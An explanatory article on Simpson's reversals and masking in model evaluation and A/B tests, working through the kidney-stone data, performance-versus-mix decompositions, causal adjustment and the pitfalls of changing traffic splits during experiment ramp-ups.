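# Simpson's reversals in machine-learning evaluation and online A/B tests

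## How a Simpson reversal arises

A Simpson reversal occurs when one option does better than another in every subgroup of the data but worse when the subgroups are combined. The options can be two medical treatments, two versions of a web page or two machine-learning models. Statisticians usually call this pattern Simpson's paradox, although it contains no contradiction. It results from the way averages combine when the two options are tested on different proportions of easy and hard cases.

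In an A/B test, a company randomly splits its users between the existing version of a product (the control) and a changed version (the treatment), then compares how the two groups behave. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes this procedure for the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing. A test set is a collection of questions or other items with known answers that developers keep out of a model's training and then use to score the model. The main result of an A/B test or a test-set evaluation is usually an average over all the data. Analysts also break it down by slice, meaning a subgroup of users, items or days.

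Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, trace the effect to Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and to Udny Yule in 1903, who illustrated it with an imaginary antitoxin that appears to work only because men and women die at different rates. Edward Simpson published his paper on the subject in 1951, and Colin Blyth named the paradox after him in 1972.

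### The kidney-stone data

The standard example comes from a hospital study, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986). It compared several ways of removing kidney stones, including open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation. A treatment counted as a success if, after three months, the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients and keyhole surgery in 289 of 350. Keyhole surgery therefore seemed more effective, and it was also cheaper, at an estimated £1,861 against £3,500.

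The same patients, split by the size of their stones, give these counts:

| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81/87 (93.1%) | 192/263 (73.0%) | 273/350 (78.0%) |
| Keyhole surgery | 234/270 (86.7%) | 55/80 (68.8%) | 289/350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery is ahead by 6.4 percentage points on small stones and by 4.3 points on large ones. Overall it is behind by 4.6.

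The reversal arises because the two treatment groups had different mixes of stone sizes. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, which are harder to clear by either method, while more than three quarters of the keyhole patients had small ones. *Confounding* (Bottou, 2018) explains that the groups differed because doctors tried to avoid open surgery, with its risk of complications, except for patients with very large stones.

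Suppose model A correctly answers 81 of 87 easy questions and 192 of 263 hard ones, while model B correctly answers 234 of 270 easy questions and 55 of 80 hard ones. Model A is more accurate on both kinds of question but has the lower total score, because three quarters of its questions were hard, compared with less than a quarter of model B's.

The table is weaker evidence about surgery than its fame suggests. The pooled gap of 4.6 points is only about one and a half standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and the gap on large stones is less than one. But the reversal would remain if every count were a thousand times larger, so a bigger sample does not by itself remove it.

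### Splitting the pooled difference

An option's mix is the share of its data that falls in each slice. Write *u* for the mix of open surgery (24.9% small stones, 75.1% large) and *v* for the mix of keyhole surgery (77.1% small, 22.9% large). Write *p* for the success rate of open surgery within a slice and *q* for that of keyhole surgery. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, set the problem up in this way for any number of slices. The pooled result for each option is then a weighted average of its slice rates, with its own mix as the weights. With Σ for a sum over the slices:

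P = Σ *u p* = 0.249 × 93.1 + 0.751 × 73.0 = 78.0

Q = Σ *v q* = 0.771 × 86.7 + 0.229 × 68.8 = 82.6

P and Q differ in two respects at once, since both the rates and the weights change between the two lines. To separate them, work out a third number: the success rate keyhole surgery would have had with its own slice rates but open surgery's mix of patients. That is Σ *u q*, or 73.2%. The step from 73.2 up to 78.0 changes only the rates, and the step from 73.2 to 82.6 changes only the mix. In symbols, adding and subtracting Σ *u q* gives

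P − Q = Σ *u*(*p* − *q*) + Σ (*u* − *v*)*q*

The sum Σ *u*(*p* − *q*) is the performance part. It averages the within-slice advantages of open surgery, and for the kidney data it is 0.249 × 6.4 + 0.751 × 4.3, or about +4.8 points. The sum Σ (*u* − *v*)*q* is the mix part, the effect of treating a different set of patients. Here it is −45.3 + 35.9, or about −9.4 points. The two parts add up to −4.6 points, the pooled difference in the table.

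The split is not unique. It could instead start from the rate that open surgery would have had on the keyhole patients, which is 88.5%. The performance part would then be +5.9 and the mix part −10.5, with the same total. An analyst who reports a split therefore has to state which mix the performance part uses. When there is a reversal, the signs are the same for either choice. If *p* is larger than *q* in every slice, every term of the performance part is positive (or zero, where a slice is empty), so only a negative mix part can make the total negative.

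### When a reversal can happen

If the two options have the same mix, *u* − *v* is zero in every slice and the mix part disappears. Only the performance part remains, and it is positive when one option is better in every slice. So **no Simpson reversal is possible between options with equal mixes**, whatever the slice rates or the number of slices. Gong and Meng reserve the word "fair" for such comparisons. The result covers any score that is a simple average over cases; scores that combine cases differently need separate analysis.

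Two groups can have the same mix without being the same size. If an A/B test sends 90% of users to the control and 10% to the treatment from start to finish, random assignment still gives both groups roughly the same proportions of, for example, new and old users or weekday and weekend visits. The match is approximate and gets closer as the sample grows. Two models that answer all the questions in the same test set have exactly the same mix. In both settings, a reversal requires something to disturb the mix, such as a traffic split that changes halfway through the test or a model that skips some of the questions.

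Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) prove in *Simpson's Paradox* that a two-slice reversal requires the two options to have different numbers of cases in at least one slice. This condition is easy to misread, because different numbers alone don't make a reversal possible. If one option has exactly twice as many cases as the other in both slices, both options have the same proportion of their cases in each slice, so no reversal can occur.

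How unequal do the mixes have to be? With two slices the mix part reduces to a single product:

(*u*₁ − *v*₁) × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

The factor *u*₁ − *v*₁ is the mix gap, the difference between the two options' shares of slice 1. The factor *q*₁ − *q*₂ is the difficulty gap, the difference between the two slices in how well the same option does. This gives a quick test. Suppose one option is better in both slices but has the larger share of the harder one. The pooled result reverses exactly when the mix gap times the difficulty gap, both taken as positive numbers, exceeds the average within-slice advantage. (To make the test exact, measure the difficulty gap on the option that loses within the slices and average the advantages with the winner's mix.)

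In the kidney data, the mix gap is 52.3 points and the difficulty gap for keyhole surgery is 17.9 points. Their product is 9.4 points, well above the average advantage of 4.8 points. With the rest of the table held fixed, the two pooled rates would be equal if 51.6% of the keyhole patients had small stones, but the actual share was 77.1%.

A reversal can occur with much smaller gaps. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay reproduce a 1976 puzzle by Martin Gardner in which black and grey hats on two tables hold blue and white poker chips. The black hat has the higher proportion of blue chips on each table, 5 of 11 against 3 of 7 on the first and 6 of 9 against 9 of 14 on the second. When the chips are combined by hat colour, grey has the higher proportion, 12 of 21 against 11 of 20. The mix gap and the difficulty gap are each under 22 points, and their product is about 4.6 points, more than black's average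 advantage of 2.5 points. Small within-slice advantages are the easiest to overturn, and careful model comparisons and A/B tests often involve them.

Two limits follow from the same arithmetic.

- **Both options must find one slice harder than the other.** If keyhole surgery did equally well on small and large stones, the difficulty gap would be zero and so would the mix part. The same holds for open surgery, by the alternative split. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove this as a necessary condition for two slices.
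- **The slice rates must overlap.** A weighted average can never leave the range of the numbers it averages. As Gong and Meng note, some pair of mixes can produce a reversal only if the losing option's best slice rate is higher than the winning option's worst. The kidney data meet the condition, since keyhole surgery's 86.7% on small stones is above open surgery's 73.0% on large ones. If open surgery had succeeded in more than 86.7% of the large-stone cases too, no allocation of patients could have hidden its lead.

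A related condition comes from 1959 work on smoking and lung cancer by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. A slicing variable can overturn a pooled difference only if it creates a difficulty gap larger than that difference, because the mix gap cannot exceed 100 points. Nickerson and Brown apply this condition to the kidney data. Across both treatments, 88% of small-stone cases and 72% of large-stone cases succeeded, a gap of 16 points against a pooled difference of 5. This comparison shows only that a reversal could occur, since a difficulty gap of any size has no effect when the mixes are equal. Nickerson and Brown go too far in treating it as a sign that a reversal will occur. Their companion calculation with correlation coefficients is the better guide because it includes the mix gap.

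Reversals can also occur with more than two slices. Nickerson and Brown mention that Alaska Airlines had a higher share of punctual flights than America West in each of five cities but a lower share overall. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay cite an analysis of Covid-19 deaths in which Italy had a lower fatality rate than China in every age group but a higher rate overall. The product formula no longer applies in such cases, but the overall difference can still be split into performance and mix parts.

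A reversal can also appear and disappear as data arrive. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay construct an endless sequence of growing tables, each containing all the earlier data. In it, one option wins both slices but loses the total, then wins everything, then loses both slices but wins the total, then loses everything, and so on. Real data would rarely behave this way, but the construction shows that a pooled result need not settle down as data accumulate, at least while the mix can keep changing.

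### Standardised results

If unequal weights cause the trouble, the obvious remedy is to use equal ones. A standardised result averages the slice rates with one fixed set of weights, applied to every option in the comparison. For the kidney data a natural choice is the stone sizes of all 700 patients, of whom 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) large:

Open surgery: 0.51 × 93.1 + 0.49 × 73.0 = 83.3%

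Keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 86.7 + 0.49 × 68.8 = 77.9%

When both treatments are given the same weights, open surgery leads by 5.4 percentage points. The two weighted rates happen to be almost the same as the pooled rates with the treatments swapped. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same weights to the same counts and also puts open surgery ahead.

Open surgery leads by 4.8 points with its own mix as the weights and by 5.9 with the keyhole mix, so the performance part of the earlier split was a standardised difference. Any fixed weights give a lead between 4.3 and 6.4 points, which are the gaps in the two slices. The weights therefore affect only the size of the lead when one option wins every slice, but they can decide the winner when the slices disagree. Gong and Meng want the investigator to choose the weights deliberately, according to the question. The weights should be the population's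 mix if the question is about the average effect in that population, and all the weight should go on one slice if it is about a patient whose stone size the doctor knows.

Standardising makes the estimate less precise. The 80 keyhole patients with large stones are 23% of their group, but their success rate gets 49% of the weight, so chance variation among them affects the standardised rate more than it did the pooled rate. If no keyhole patients had large stones, the standardised rate could not be calculated, because there would be no large-stone success rate to weight.

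The correction also accounts only for the variables the analyst chose to slice by. Bottou suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon may have influenced both the choice of operation and its outcome. If so, a further split might reverse the conclusion again. Whether a variable should be held fixed depends on what causes what, and statisticians have argued about that since Simpson's paper.

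### Masking

Much of the literature uses "Simpson's paradox" for weaker effects too. Masking is the better word when pooling hides or shrinks a difference between slices, or lets one slice outweigh another, without a strict reversal. The kidney data can show the boundary. Keep all four slice rates and open surgery's mix as they were, so that its pooled rate stays at 78.0%, and vary only the share of keyhole patients who had small stones:

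| Keyhole patients with small stones | Keyhole pooled rate | Pooled lead of open surgery | Effect of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9% (same mix as open surgery) | 73.2% | +4.8 points | None |
| 40% | 75.9% | +2.1 points | Masking: the lead shrinks |
| 51.6% | 78.0% | 0 | Masking: the lead vanishes |
| 77.1% (the actual data) | 82.6% | −4.6 points | Simpson reversal |

In every row, open surgery is better by 6.4 and 4.3 points within the slices. The mix affects the pooled result in the same way throughout, and only the strength of the effect changes, so the mix is worth checking even when the pooled winner is right. An A/B test that reports a gain of 2 points when every slice gained at least 4 identifies the right winner but understates the gain by at least half.

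Simpson's 1951 medical example was a case of masking. In his invented data, 8 of 13 treated men survived, compared with 4 of 7 untreated men, and 12 of 27 treated women survived, compared with 2 of 5 untreated women. The survival rate was about 4.4 percentage points higher among the treated for each sex. This advantage disappears in the pooled data, where exactly half of each group survived (20 of 40 treated and 6 of 12 untreated). Nickerson and Brown call this disappearance the weak form of the paradox and a reversal the strong form.

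Published definitions of Simpson's paradox differ in which cases they include. An option can be ahead, level or behind in each of two slices and in the total, which gives 27 combinations, and Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay show that all 27 can occur. Two are strict reversals. In two more, both slices favour the same option and the total is level, as in Simpson's table. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay's definition includes all four. Blyth's definition allows ties within the slices, so it also includes data with a difference in the total but none in either slice, as in Yule's antitoxin example. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay also mention a textbook that counts a mere reduction in the size of a difference. A report of "Simpson's paradox" may therefore refer to any of these patterns, and readers need the slice results to tell which.

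Totals can hide a large difference between models even when the mixes are identical. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, 900 easy and 100 hard. Model A gets 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, while model B gets 88% and 55%. The totals are 85.0% for A and 84.7% for B. Neither model wins both slices, and a Simpson reversal is impossible because the mixes are identical. But anyone who sees only the totals will conclude that the models are about equal and miss that B is 15 points better on the hard questions.

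## Which result to act on, the debate since 1951

When the slices and the total disagree, the counts alone do not determine which to act on, because the same counts can come from situations that call for opposite choices. Edward Simpson demonstrated this in 1951 by labelling the same 52 invented observations in two ways.

### Simpson's two readings

Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, imagined an investigator who wants to know whether court cards (kings, queens and knaves) are more common in one colour than in the other. A baby has been playing with the pack and has dirtied some of the cards, with a preference for red cards over black and for court cards over plain ones. The investigator counts the dirty and clean cards separately:

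| Share of court cards | Dirty cards | Clean cards | Whole pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4/12 (33.3%) | 2/14 (14.3%) | 6/26 (23.1%) |
| Black | 3/8 (37.5%) | 3/18 (16.7%) | 6/26 (23.1%) |

Court cards are more common among the black cards than the red in both slices, but equally common in the whole pack. The whole pack gives the sensible answer, since every full pack has six red and six black court cards. The differences within the slices come only from which cards the baby picked up.

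Simpson then relabeled dirty and clean as male and female, plain and court as treated and untreated, and red and black as alive and dead. This gives the medical example from the previous section, in which treatment is associated with higher survival in each sex but not in the two combined. This time Simpson favored the results for each sex, because a treatment that helps both men and women can hardly be worthless to people in general.

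Simpson also worked out when pooling leaves the odds ratio, his measure of association, unchanged. The odds of survival are the number of survivors divided by the number of deaths, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. In the medical example it is 1.2 for each sex and exactly 1 in the total. Simpson proved that when the slices share the same odds ratio, the total has that ratio too only if the slicing variable is unrelated to the outcome within each treatment group, or unrelated to treatment within each outcome. An analyst can use this condition to check whether the choice between slices and total matters, but Simpson gave no rule for making the choice when it does.

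### The next patient and the next plant

Lindley and Novick repeated the exercise with a full reversal in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, a 1979 technical report that became a journal article in 1981. In their invented data, 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 40% of untreated patients. But the untreated do better within each sex, with recovery rates of 70% against 60% among men and 30% against 20% among women. Three quarters of the treated patients are men, compared with one quarter of the untreated.

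Lindley and Novick say a doctor should not treat a new patient whose sex is unknown. They then apply the same numbers to farming. The treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. In this version, the farmer should sow the white variety, which has the better overall result.

They justify the two answers by asking which past cases the next case resembles. They call a set of cases exchangeable for someone if that person's probabilities for the outcomes would stay the same however the cases were reordered. A new patient may be exchangeable with past patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. If so, the chance of recovery under treatment is 60% for a man and 20% for a woman, and the doctor needs only the chance that this patient is a man.

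The pooled result implicitly sets that chance at 75%, the share of men among patients treated in the past. But a doctor who does not know the patient's sex cannot be influenced by it, so the right figure is the share of men in the population, about 50%:

Treated: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40%

Untreated: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50%

In the plant example, variety influences height. A new white plant will grow tall about as often as earlier white plants did, so the 75% is correct and the pooled result is the one to act on.

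The farming case seems to break the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which someone who would prefer an act whether they knew an event to be true or false should also prefer it without knowing. Lindley and Novick reply that the principle does not apply, because once a plant has grown tall it is too late to choose its variety.

Much of this reasoning sounds causal, and Lindley and Novick considered stating it in causal terms. They decided against it because they knew of no adequate definition of a cause. Lindley later regretted the decision, according to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

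### Pearl's rule

Pearl (2013) argues in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that the information missing from the table is which variables cause which. The table below shows Lindley and Novick's counts multiplied by 100 and applied to two versions of a shopping app. A success is a user who buys something.

| | Slice A | Slice B | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 1,800/3,000 (60%) | 200/1,000 (20%) | 2,000/4,000 (50%) |
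| Old version | 700/1,000 (70%) | 900/3,000 (30%) | 1,600/4,000 (40%) |

Suppose slice A contains users with newer phones and slice B contains users with older ones. Users chose whether to install the new version. Those with newer phones installed it more often, and they also buy more with either version.

The company wants to know what would happen if it gave everyone the new version. Pearl writes this as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of outcome Y if someone sets the option to X. It differs from P(Y | X), the proportion of Y among the people who happened to have X. Two assumptions connect them:

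- Changing the version does not change anyone's phone, so each slice *z* keeps its share of all users, P(*z*).
- Within a slice, the people who installed the new version are otherwise comparable to those who did not, so the observed purchase rate P(Y | X, *z*) is also the rate that would follow from giving everyone in the slice that version.

Together they give the adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, *z*) P(*z*)

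The formula sums over the slices and weights each slice's rate by its share of all users, which makes it a standardised result. The pooled result uses the same rates but weights them by P(*z* | X), the mix of slices among users who had that version. Half of all users have newer phones, so the new version would achieve 40% and the old version 50%, and the company should keep the old version.

Now suppose the company assigned the versions at random and the slices are based on loading speed. Slice A contains users whose pages loaded within a second, and slice B contains the rest. The new version has lighter pages, which loaded within a second for 75% of its users, compared with 25% for the old version. The version now affects which slice a user falls in, so the first assumption fails. The pooled result is right, and the new version raises purchases by 10 points.

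In both stories, the split from the previous section divides the pooled difference of +10 points into a performance part of −10 and a mix part of +20. The company should remove the mix part in the phone-age story, because it comes from who chose to install the new version. In the loading-speed story, the mix part is a benefit of the new version and the reason for the redesign, so the company should keep it.

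It is tempting to conclude that the new version would be worse if loading speeds were equal. The table does not support that either. Suppose a quarter of users have strong connections, half have medium ones and a quarter have weak ones, with these purchase rates:

| Connection | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70%, fast pages | 70%, fast pages |
| Medium | 35%, slow pages | 55%, fast pages |
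| Weak | 20%, slow pages | 20%, slow pages |

These figures reproduce every percentage in the app table. The new version is much better for users with medium connections and no worse for anyone else, but it is 10 points behind in both slices. Its lighter pages move users with medium connections from the slow slice to the fast one, where they lower the new version's average because they buy less than users with strong connections. The new version's average also falls in the slow slice, because only users with weak connections remain there. Random assignment made the users of the two versions comparable overall, but slicing by loading speed made them differ within each slice. The same problem arises in an A/B test when a new feature moves users into a different activity segment.

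Pearl's "sure-thing theorem" explains why the stories differ. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, if the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups. This is the equal-mix result of the previous section, applied to the effects of actions. Pearl thinks people find the reversal so surprising because they read the table as showing effects, and by the theorem a drug that harms both men and women cannot benefit people overall.

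### Which variables to slice by

The usual rule is to slice by variables fixed before anyone received an option, not by variables the option can change. Pearl's general condition, the back-door criterion, is more precise. An analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Any chain of arrows that connects the option to the outcome and has an arrow pointing *into* the option can carry an association that the option did not cause. A suitable slicing variable must block all such chains and must not be affected by the option.

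Slicing by a common cause, such as phone age, removes the association that it creates between its effects. But slicing by a common effect can make unrelated causes appear related. For example, two coin tosses are unrelated, but if you know that at least one coin landed tails and then learn that the first landed heads, you can infer that the second landed tails. The dirt on Simpson's cards is a common effect, since both colour and rank influenced which cards the baby handled.

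A variable's date is not a reliable guide to whether to slice by it, because the variable may be a common effect of two others. Suppose curious users are more likely to install the new app and to write to customer support. Users with billing problems also write to support, and they buy less. Curiosity affects purchases only through the new version, and billing problems do not affect installation. Whether someone wrote to support last month is fixed before the choice of version, but slicing by it creates a bias. Among people who wrote, those who are less curious are more likely to have the old version and to have had a billing problem, so the old version's users in that slice buy unusually little. The pooled result does not have this bias. A company might look up phone models only after the comparison has finished, but it should still slice by them, because the version did not affect them.

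The diagram has to come from knowledge of the situation. Pearl points out that a diagram with a common cause and one with a variable changed by the option can generate the same tables, so more data of the same kind cannot show which diagram is correct. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, likewise treats the paradox as a question of which variables to adjust for, and warns against settling it by statistical criteria.

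Sometimes neither the combined result nor the subgroup results are right, because a further common cause is unmeasured. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay suspect this possibility is only a mathematical artefact, since they know of no published example of the paradox in which neither table gives the right answer. The kidney-stone data may be a counterexample if, as Bottou suggested, the availability of experienced surgeons was an unmeasured common cause.

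### What randomisation buys

Random assignment removes every arrow into the option, because nothing about a user can influence which version a random number generator selects. This leaves no back-door chains to block. In expectation, the two groups have the same mix of every variable fixed beforehand, including variables that nobody measured or thought of, which slicing by recorded variables cannot offer. A randomised comparison of the two app versions would have balanced phone age, as well as curiosity, income and billing problems.

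"In expectation" means on average over many repetitions of the test, and a single test will still have some imbalance. If half of all users have newer phones, the two groups' shares of newer phones will typically differ by chance by about 11 percentage points with 40 users per version and about 1.1 points with 4,000. In the phone-age example, the old version leads by 10 points within slices and the difficulty gap is 40 points, so a reversal requires the shares to differ by more than 25 points. With 40 users per version, random assignment would put the old version at that much of a disadvantage in about one test in a hundred. With 4,000, this would practically never happen.

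Chance differences in mix can still reverse small effects in larger tests. If the lead within slices were only 0.4 points, a mix gap of just over 1 point would reverse it, and such a reversal would occur in nearly one in five tests with 4,000 users per version. This is chance error, not bias. The standard error of the pooled difference in such a test is about 1.1 points and already accounts for the imbalance, so a careful analyst would not claim to have detected a difference of 0.4 points.

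Lindley and Novick value randomisation less than most experimenters do. They consider it useful but not strictly necessary, because what matters is the judgement that the allocation is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. They observe that scientists discard a random allocation if it looks odd, and they recommend first balancing the groups on any factor thought to matter. They do grant that randomisation helps other people trust the allocation, which is important when the person running a test has a stake in the result.

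Randomisation prevents confounding in the pooled comparison only while the assignment probabilities stay the same. Suppose a company gives the new version to 10% of users on Friday and to 50% on Saturday. Assignment is random on each day, but Saturday visitors make up a larger share of the new version's data than of the old version's. If Saturday visitors also behave differently, the day influences both the version and the outcome. It is then a common cause, like phone age, and the analyst has to compare the versions separately for each day.

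### Confounding, weights and populations

Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011) argue in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* that the paradox disappears once knowledge of the subject guides the analysis. On this view, the phone-age example is ordinary confounding, the distortion that arises when a common cause influences both the option and the outcome. They also maintain that statisticians had explained the discrepancy in causal terms half a century before Simpson. Pearl disputes this history, arguing that Simpson and his predecessors lacked the vocabulary for a causal explanation, but the two sides agree on how to analyse the data.

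Hernán and colleagues separate confounding from non-collapsibility, a property of certain measures that earlier writers had also used to explain the paradox. For example, suppose two options are each tested on an equal number of easy and hard cases. One succeeds in 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, the other in 50% and 10%. The odds ratio is 9 in each slice, but the pooled success rates of 70% and 30% give an odds ratio of 5.4. The difference in success rates is 40 percentage points both within each slice and in the pooled data. A team that reports odds ratios can therefore see an effect shrink when it pools the slices, even in a perfectly balanced test.

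Gong and Meng attribute the error to the weights, and call a comparison fair only if both options have the same mix. They prove that Simpson's paradox is equivalent to using a pair of aggregation rules that lead to "sure loss", meaning that a person who bet according to the resulting judgements would be certain to lose money overall. For example, a person would be in this position if they would bet on the new app before learning a user's phone age, but on the old app after learning it, whatever the age was. This diagnosis fits the phone-age example well. In the loading-speed example, however, requiring equal mixes would reject the correct answer, because the new version caused the difference in mix. An analyst who uses the equal-weights rule therefore first has to make a causal judgement about which mixes an option is allowed to change.

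Others hold that which result to act on depends on the question being asked or on the population one intends to serve. In *The logic of Simpson's paradox*, Bandyopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2011) separate why the reversal surprises people from what to do about it, and think the second question has no unique answer. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay add that either table can be the right one for the same data in the same context, depending on what someone wants to know.

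The choice of population matters, but it does not replace the causal question. If the company launches its app in a country where only 20% of users have newer phones, the phone-age rates predict 28% for the new version and 38% for the old. In the loading-speed story, the same reweighting would put the new version 10 points behind in every country. Its true gain is 20 points times the share of users with medium connections, so it could be large in one country and close to zero in another. Slice rates can be reweighted for a new population only if the version a user gets cannot change which slice they fall into.

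### When only a forecast is needed

Suppose the company plans no change and only wants to predict next month's purchases, with users choosing between the two versions as before. If each version keeps its present mix of phones, the pooled rates of 50% and 40% are the correct forecasts, and the standardised rates of 40% and 50% are wrong for both versions. Confounding is not a problem here because the company isn't estimating an effect. In Pearl's notation, it needs P(Y | X) rather than P(Y | do(X)). P(Y | X) takes into account that someone who has chosen the new version probably has a newer phone and is therefore more likely to buy.

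If the company knows that the mixes will change, it should weight the slice rates by each version's own future mix. Say newer phones will make up 60% of the new version's users and 15% of the old version's:

New version: 0.60 × 60 + 0.40 × 20 = 44%

Old version: 0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 30 = 36%

The weights are unequal, which would make a comparison of the versions unfair but is correct for a forecast. Lindley and Novick's approach fits forecasting most naturally, since its first step is to identify which past cases the next one resembles.

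The right result for a descriptive comparison also depends on the question. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes demographer Nathan Keyfitz's example from Canadian data for 1971 to 1976. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), but fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95), because 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families were smaller. A publisher who wants the average number of children in French-speaking homes across Canada needs the national figure of 1.85, while someone studying whether language is associated with family size among people in the same region needs the regional figures.

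Forecasts still depend on the rate within each slice staying the same when the mix of slices changes. *Causal inference I recommend the classical approach* (2019), a post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that selection and confounding become problems again whenever a prediction concerns cases outside the original data. It treats a causal model as a special case of a predictive model, one that predicts what would happen if some treatment were applied.

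The loading-speed story shows how such a forecast can fail. If the company bought faster servers and every page loaded within a second, it would know the future mix exactly, because both versions would have 100% fast pages. Based on the table, the old version's purchase rate would then seem to be 70%. But that 70% comes entirely from users with strong connections, the only people for whom the old version was ever fast. Nobody has observed how often the other three quarters of users would buy if the old version loaded quickly for them.

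## A/B tests whose traffic split changes, since 2009

Companies usually show a risky new variant to a small share of users first, check for bugs and sharp drops in metrics, and then raise the share in steps, a process engineers call a ramp-up. Drawing on their work at Microsoft, Crook, Frasca and colleagues reported in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009) that a ramp-up makes it easy to pick the wrong winner because of Simpson's paradox. Each user still gets a variant at random, but the odds change from one step to the next, so the share of data from each day can differ greatly between the two variants.

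### Friday and Saturday

Slides from Microsoft (2009) by Ronny Kohavi, one of the paper's authors, work through an example with a million users a day. The treatment gets 1% of users on Friday and 50% on Saturday. The table shows how many users converted, meaning that they did what the company hoped for, such as buying something:

| | Friday | Saturday | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20,000/990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000/500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000/1,490,000 (1.68%) |
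| Treatment | 230/10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000/500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230/510,000 (1.22%) |

The treatment's conversion rate is 0.28 percentage points higher than the control's on Friday and 0.20 points higher on Saturday, but 0.46 points lower over the two days combined, which is a strict Simpson reversal. This happens because users converted twice as often on Friday, when the control got two thirds of its users, while the treatment got 98% of its users on Saturday. Kohavi calls the example simplified, so the counts illustrate the mechanism and may not come from any particular test.

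Multiplying the mix gap of 64.5 points by the control's difficulty gap of 1.02 points gives 0.66 points, more than three times the treatment's average advantage of 0.20 points.

A significance test doesn't protect against this reversal, because the usual formula puts the treatment's pooled deficit at about 24 standard errors. An analyst who looked only at the total would almost certainly reject the better variant. Starting the treatment at 10% or even 25% of Friday's traffic would also have produced a reversal, because with the same daily rates the control has the higher pooled rate whenever that share is below about 28%.

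Each day had a million users, so a standardised result gives the days equal weight:

Control: 0.5 × 2.02 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 1.51%

Treatment: 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 × 1.20 = 1.75%

The treatment now leads by 0.24 points, but the estimate is much less precise than one might expect from two million users, because half of the treatment's rate comes from the 10,000 people who saw it on Friday. The lead is about 3 standard errors, whereas Saturday's lead of 0.20 points is nearly 10. Dropping Friday would therefore give a more precise estimate, but it would apply only to Saturdays.

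Microsoft's slides explain that the early steps of a ramp-up contain little information because the sample a test needs grows with the square of the precision it aims for. Detecting a 0.1% change takes 10,000 times as many users as detecting a 10% change, so a first step with 0.1% of users can reveal a severe problem but is too small to measure a normal improvement. The slides recommend a short ramp-up to an equal split, which also limits how much data the early steps contribute.

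### Keeping the mixes equal

A company can also ramp up without changing the ratio between the variants. Suppose that on Friday 10,000 users get the treatment, 10,000 get the control and the other 980,000 stay outside the test. On Saturday each variant gets 500,000 users. Each variant then has 2% of its users on Friday, and with the same daily rates the pooled results are 1.22% for the treatment and 1.02% for the control, which correctly puts the treatment ahead. The risk to the business on Friday is the same as before.

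Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, also says in its help pages that changing the share of all traffic that enters a test doesn't cause Simpson's paradox, but changing how the test divides that traffic between variants can. It advises customers who want a different split to pause the test, duplicate it and publish the copy as a new experiment. This works as long as nobody later pools the two experiments' results. Wingify's *Avoiding Misinterpretations in Data Analysis* describes a competing product that warns users who try to change the split of a running test and labels the test as faulty if they go ahead.

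### When early users differ from late ones

Weekdays are easy to see in the data, but people who arrive early in a test may also differ from those who arrive late in ways that nobody recorded. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates this problem for a fantasy football site, where users pick real players for an imaginary team each week. The simulated test measures whether showing advanced player statistics leads more people to buy a premium account.

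The simulation has 2,000,000 users, whose first visits are spread evenly over one week. Each user gets a variant at the first visit and keeps it. Frequent visitors tend to turn up early, so they make up 75% of the arrivals in the first half of the week and 25% in the second half. The site assigns 10% of new arrivals to the new variant in the first half and 50% in the second. The blog calls each period with a constant split an epoch. These are the shares of users who bought a premium account:

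| | First epoch | Second epoch | Pooled result | Epochs weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current variant | 2.95% | 4.83% | 3.62% | 3.89% |
| New variant | 3.40% | 4.06% | 3.95% | 3.73% |

The pooled result favours the new variant by 0.33 points. In a second run of the simulation, the site kept the 90/10 split all week and the current variant won by 3.90% to 3.71%, so the ramp-up alone made the site choose the inferior variant in the first run.

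This is not a strict Simpson reversal, however, because the slices disagree. The new variant wins the first epoch and the current one wins the second. The blog also notes that frequent users prefer the new variant and infrequent users the current one. The epoch rates imply that about 2.0% of frequent users buy under the current variant and 3.1% under the new one, while about 5.8% of infrequent users buy under the current variant and 4.4% under the new one. Infrequent users are more likely to buy under either variant. They make up 67% of the new variant's users, compared with 43% of the current variant's, because most of the new variant's users arrived late.

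The decision is as wrong as it would be after a strict reversal, but looking at the slices helps less. In Microsoft's example, comparing the variants on each day would show that the treatment won both days. On the football site, each variant wins one epoch, so the analyst also needs the right weights. The blog standardises over the epochs, weighting each by its share of all users, whichever variant they saw.

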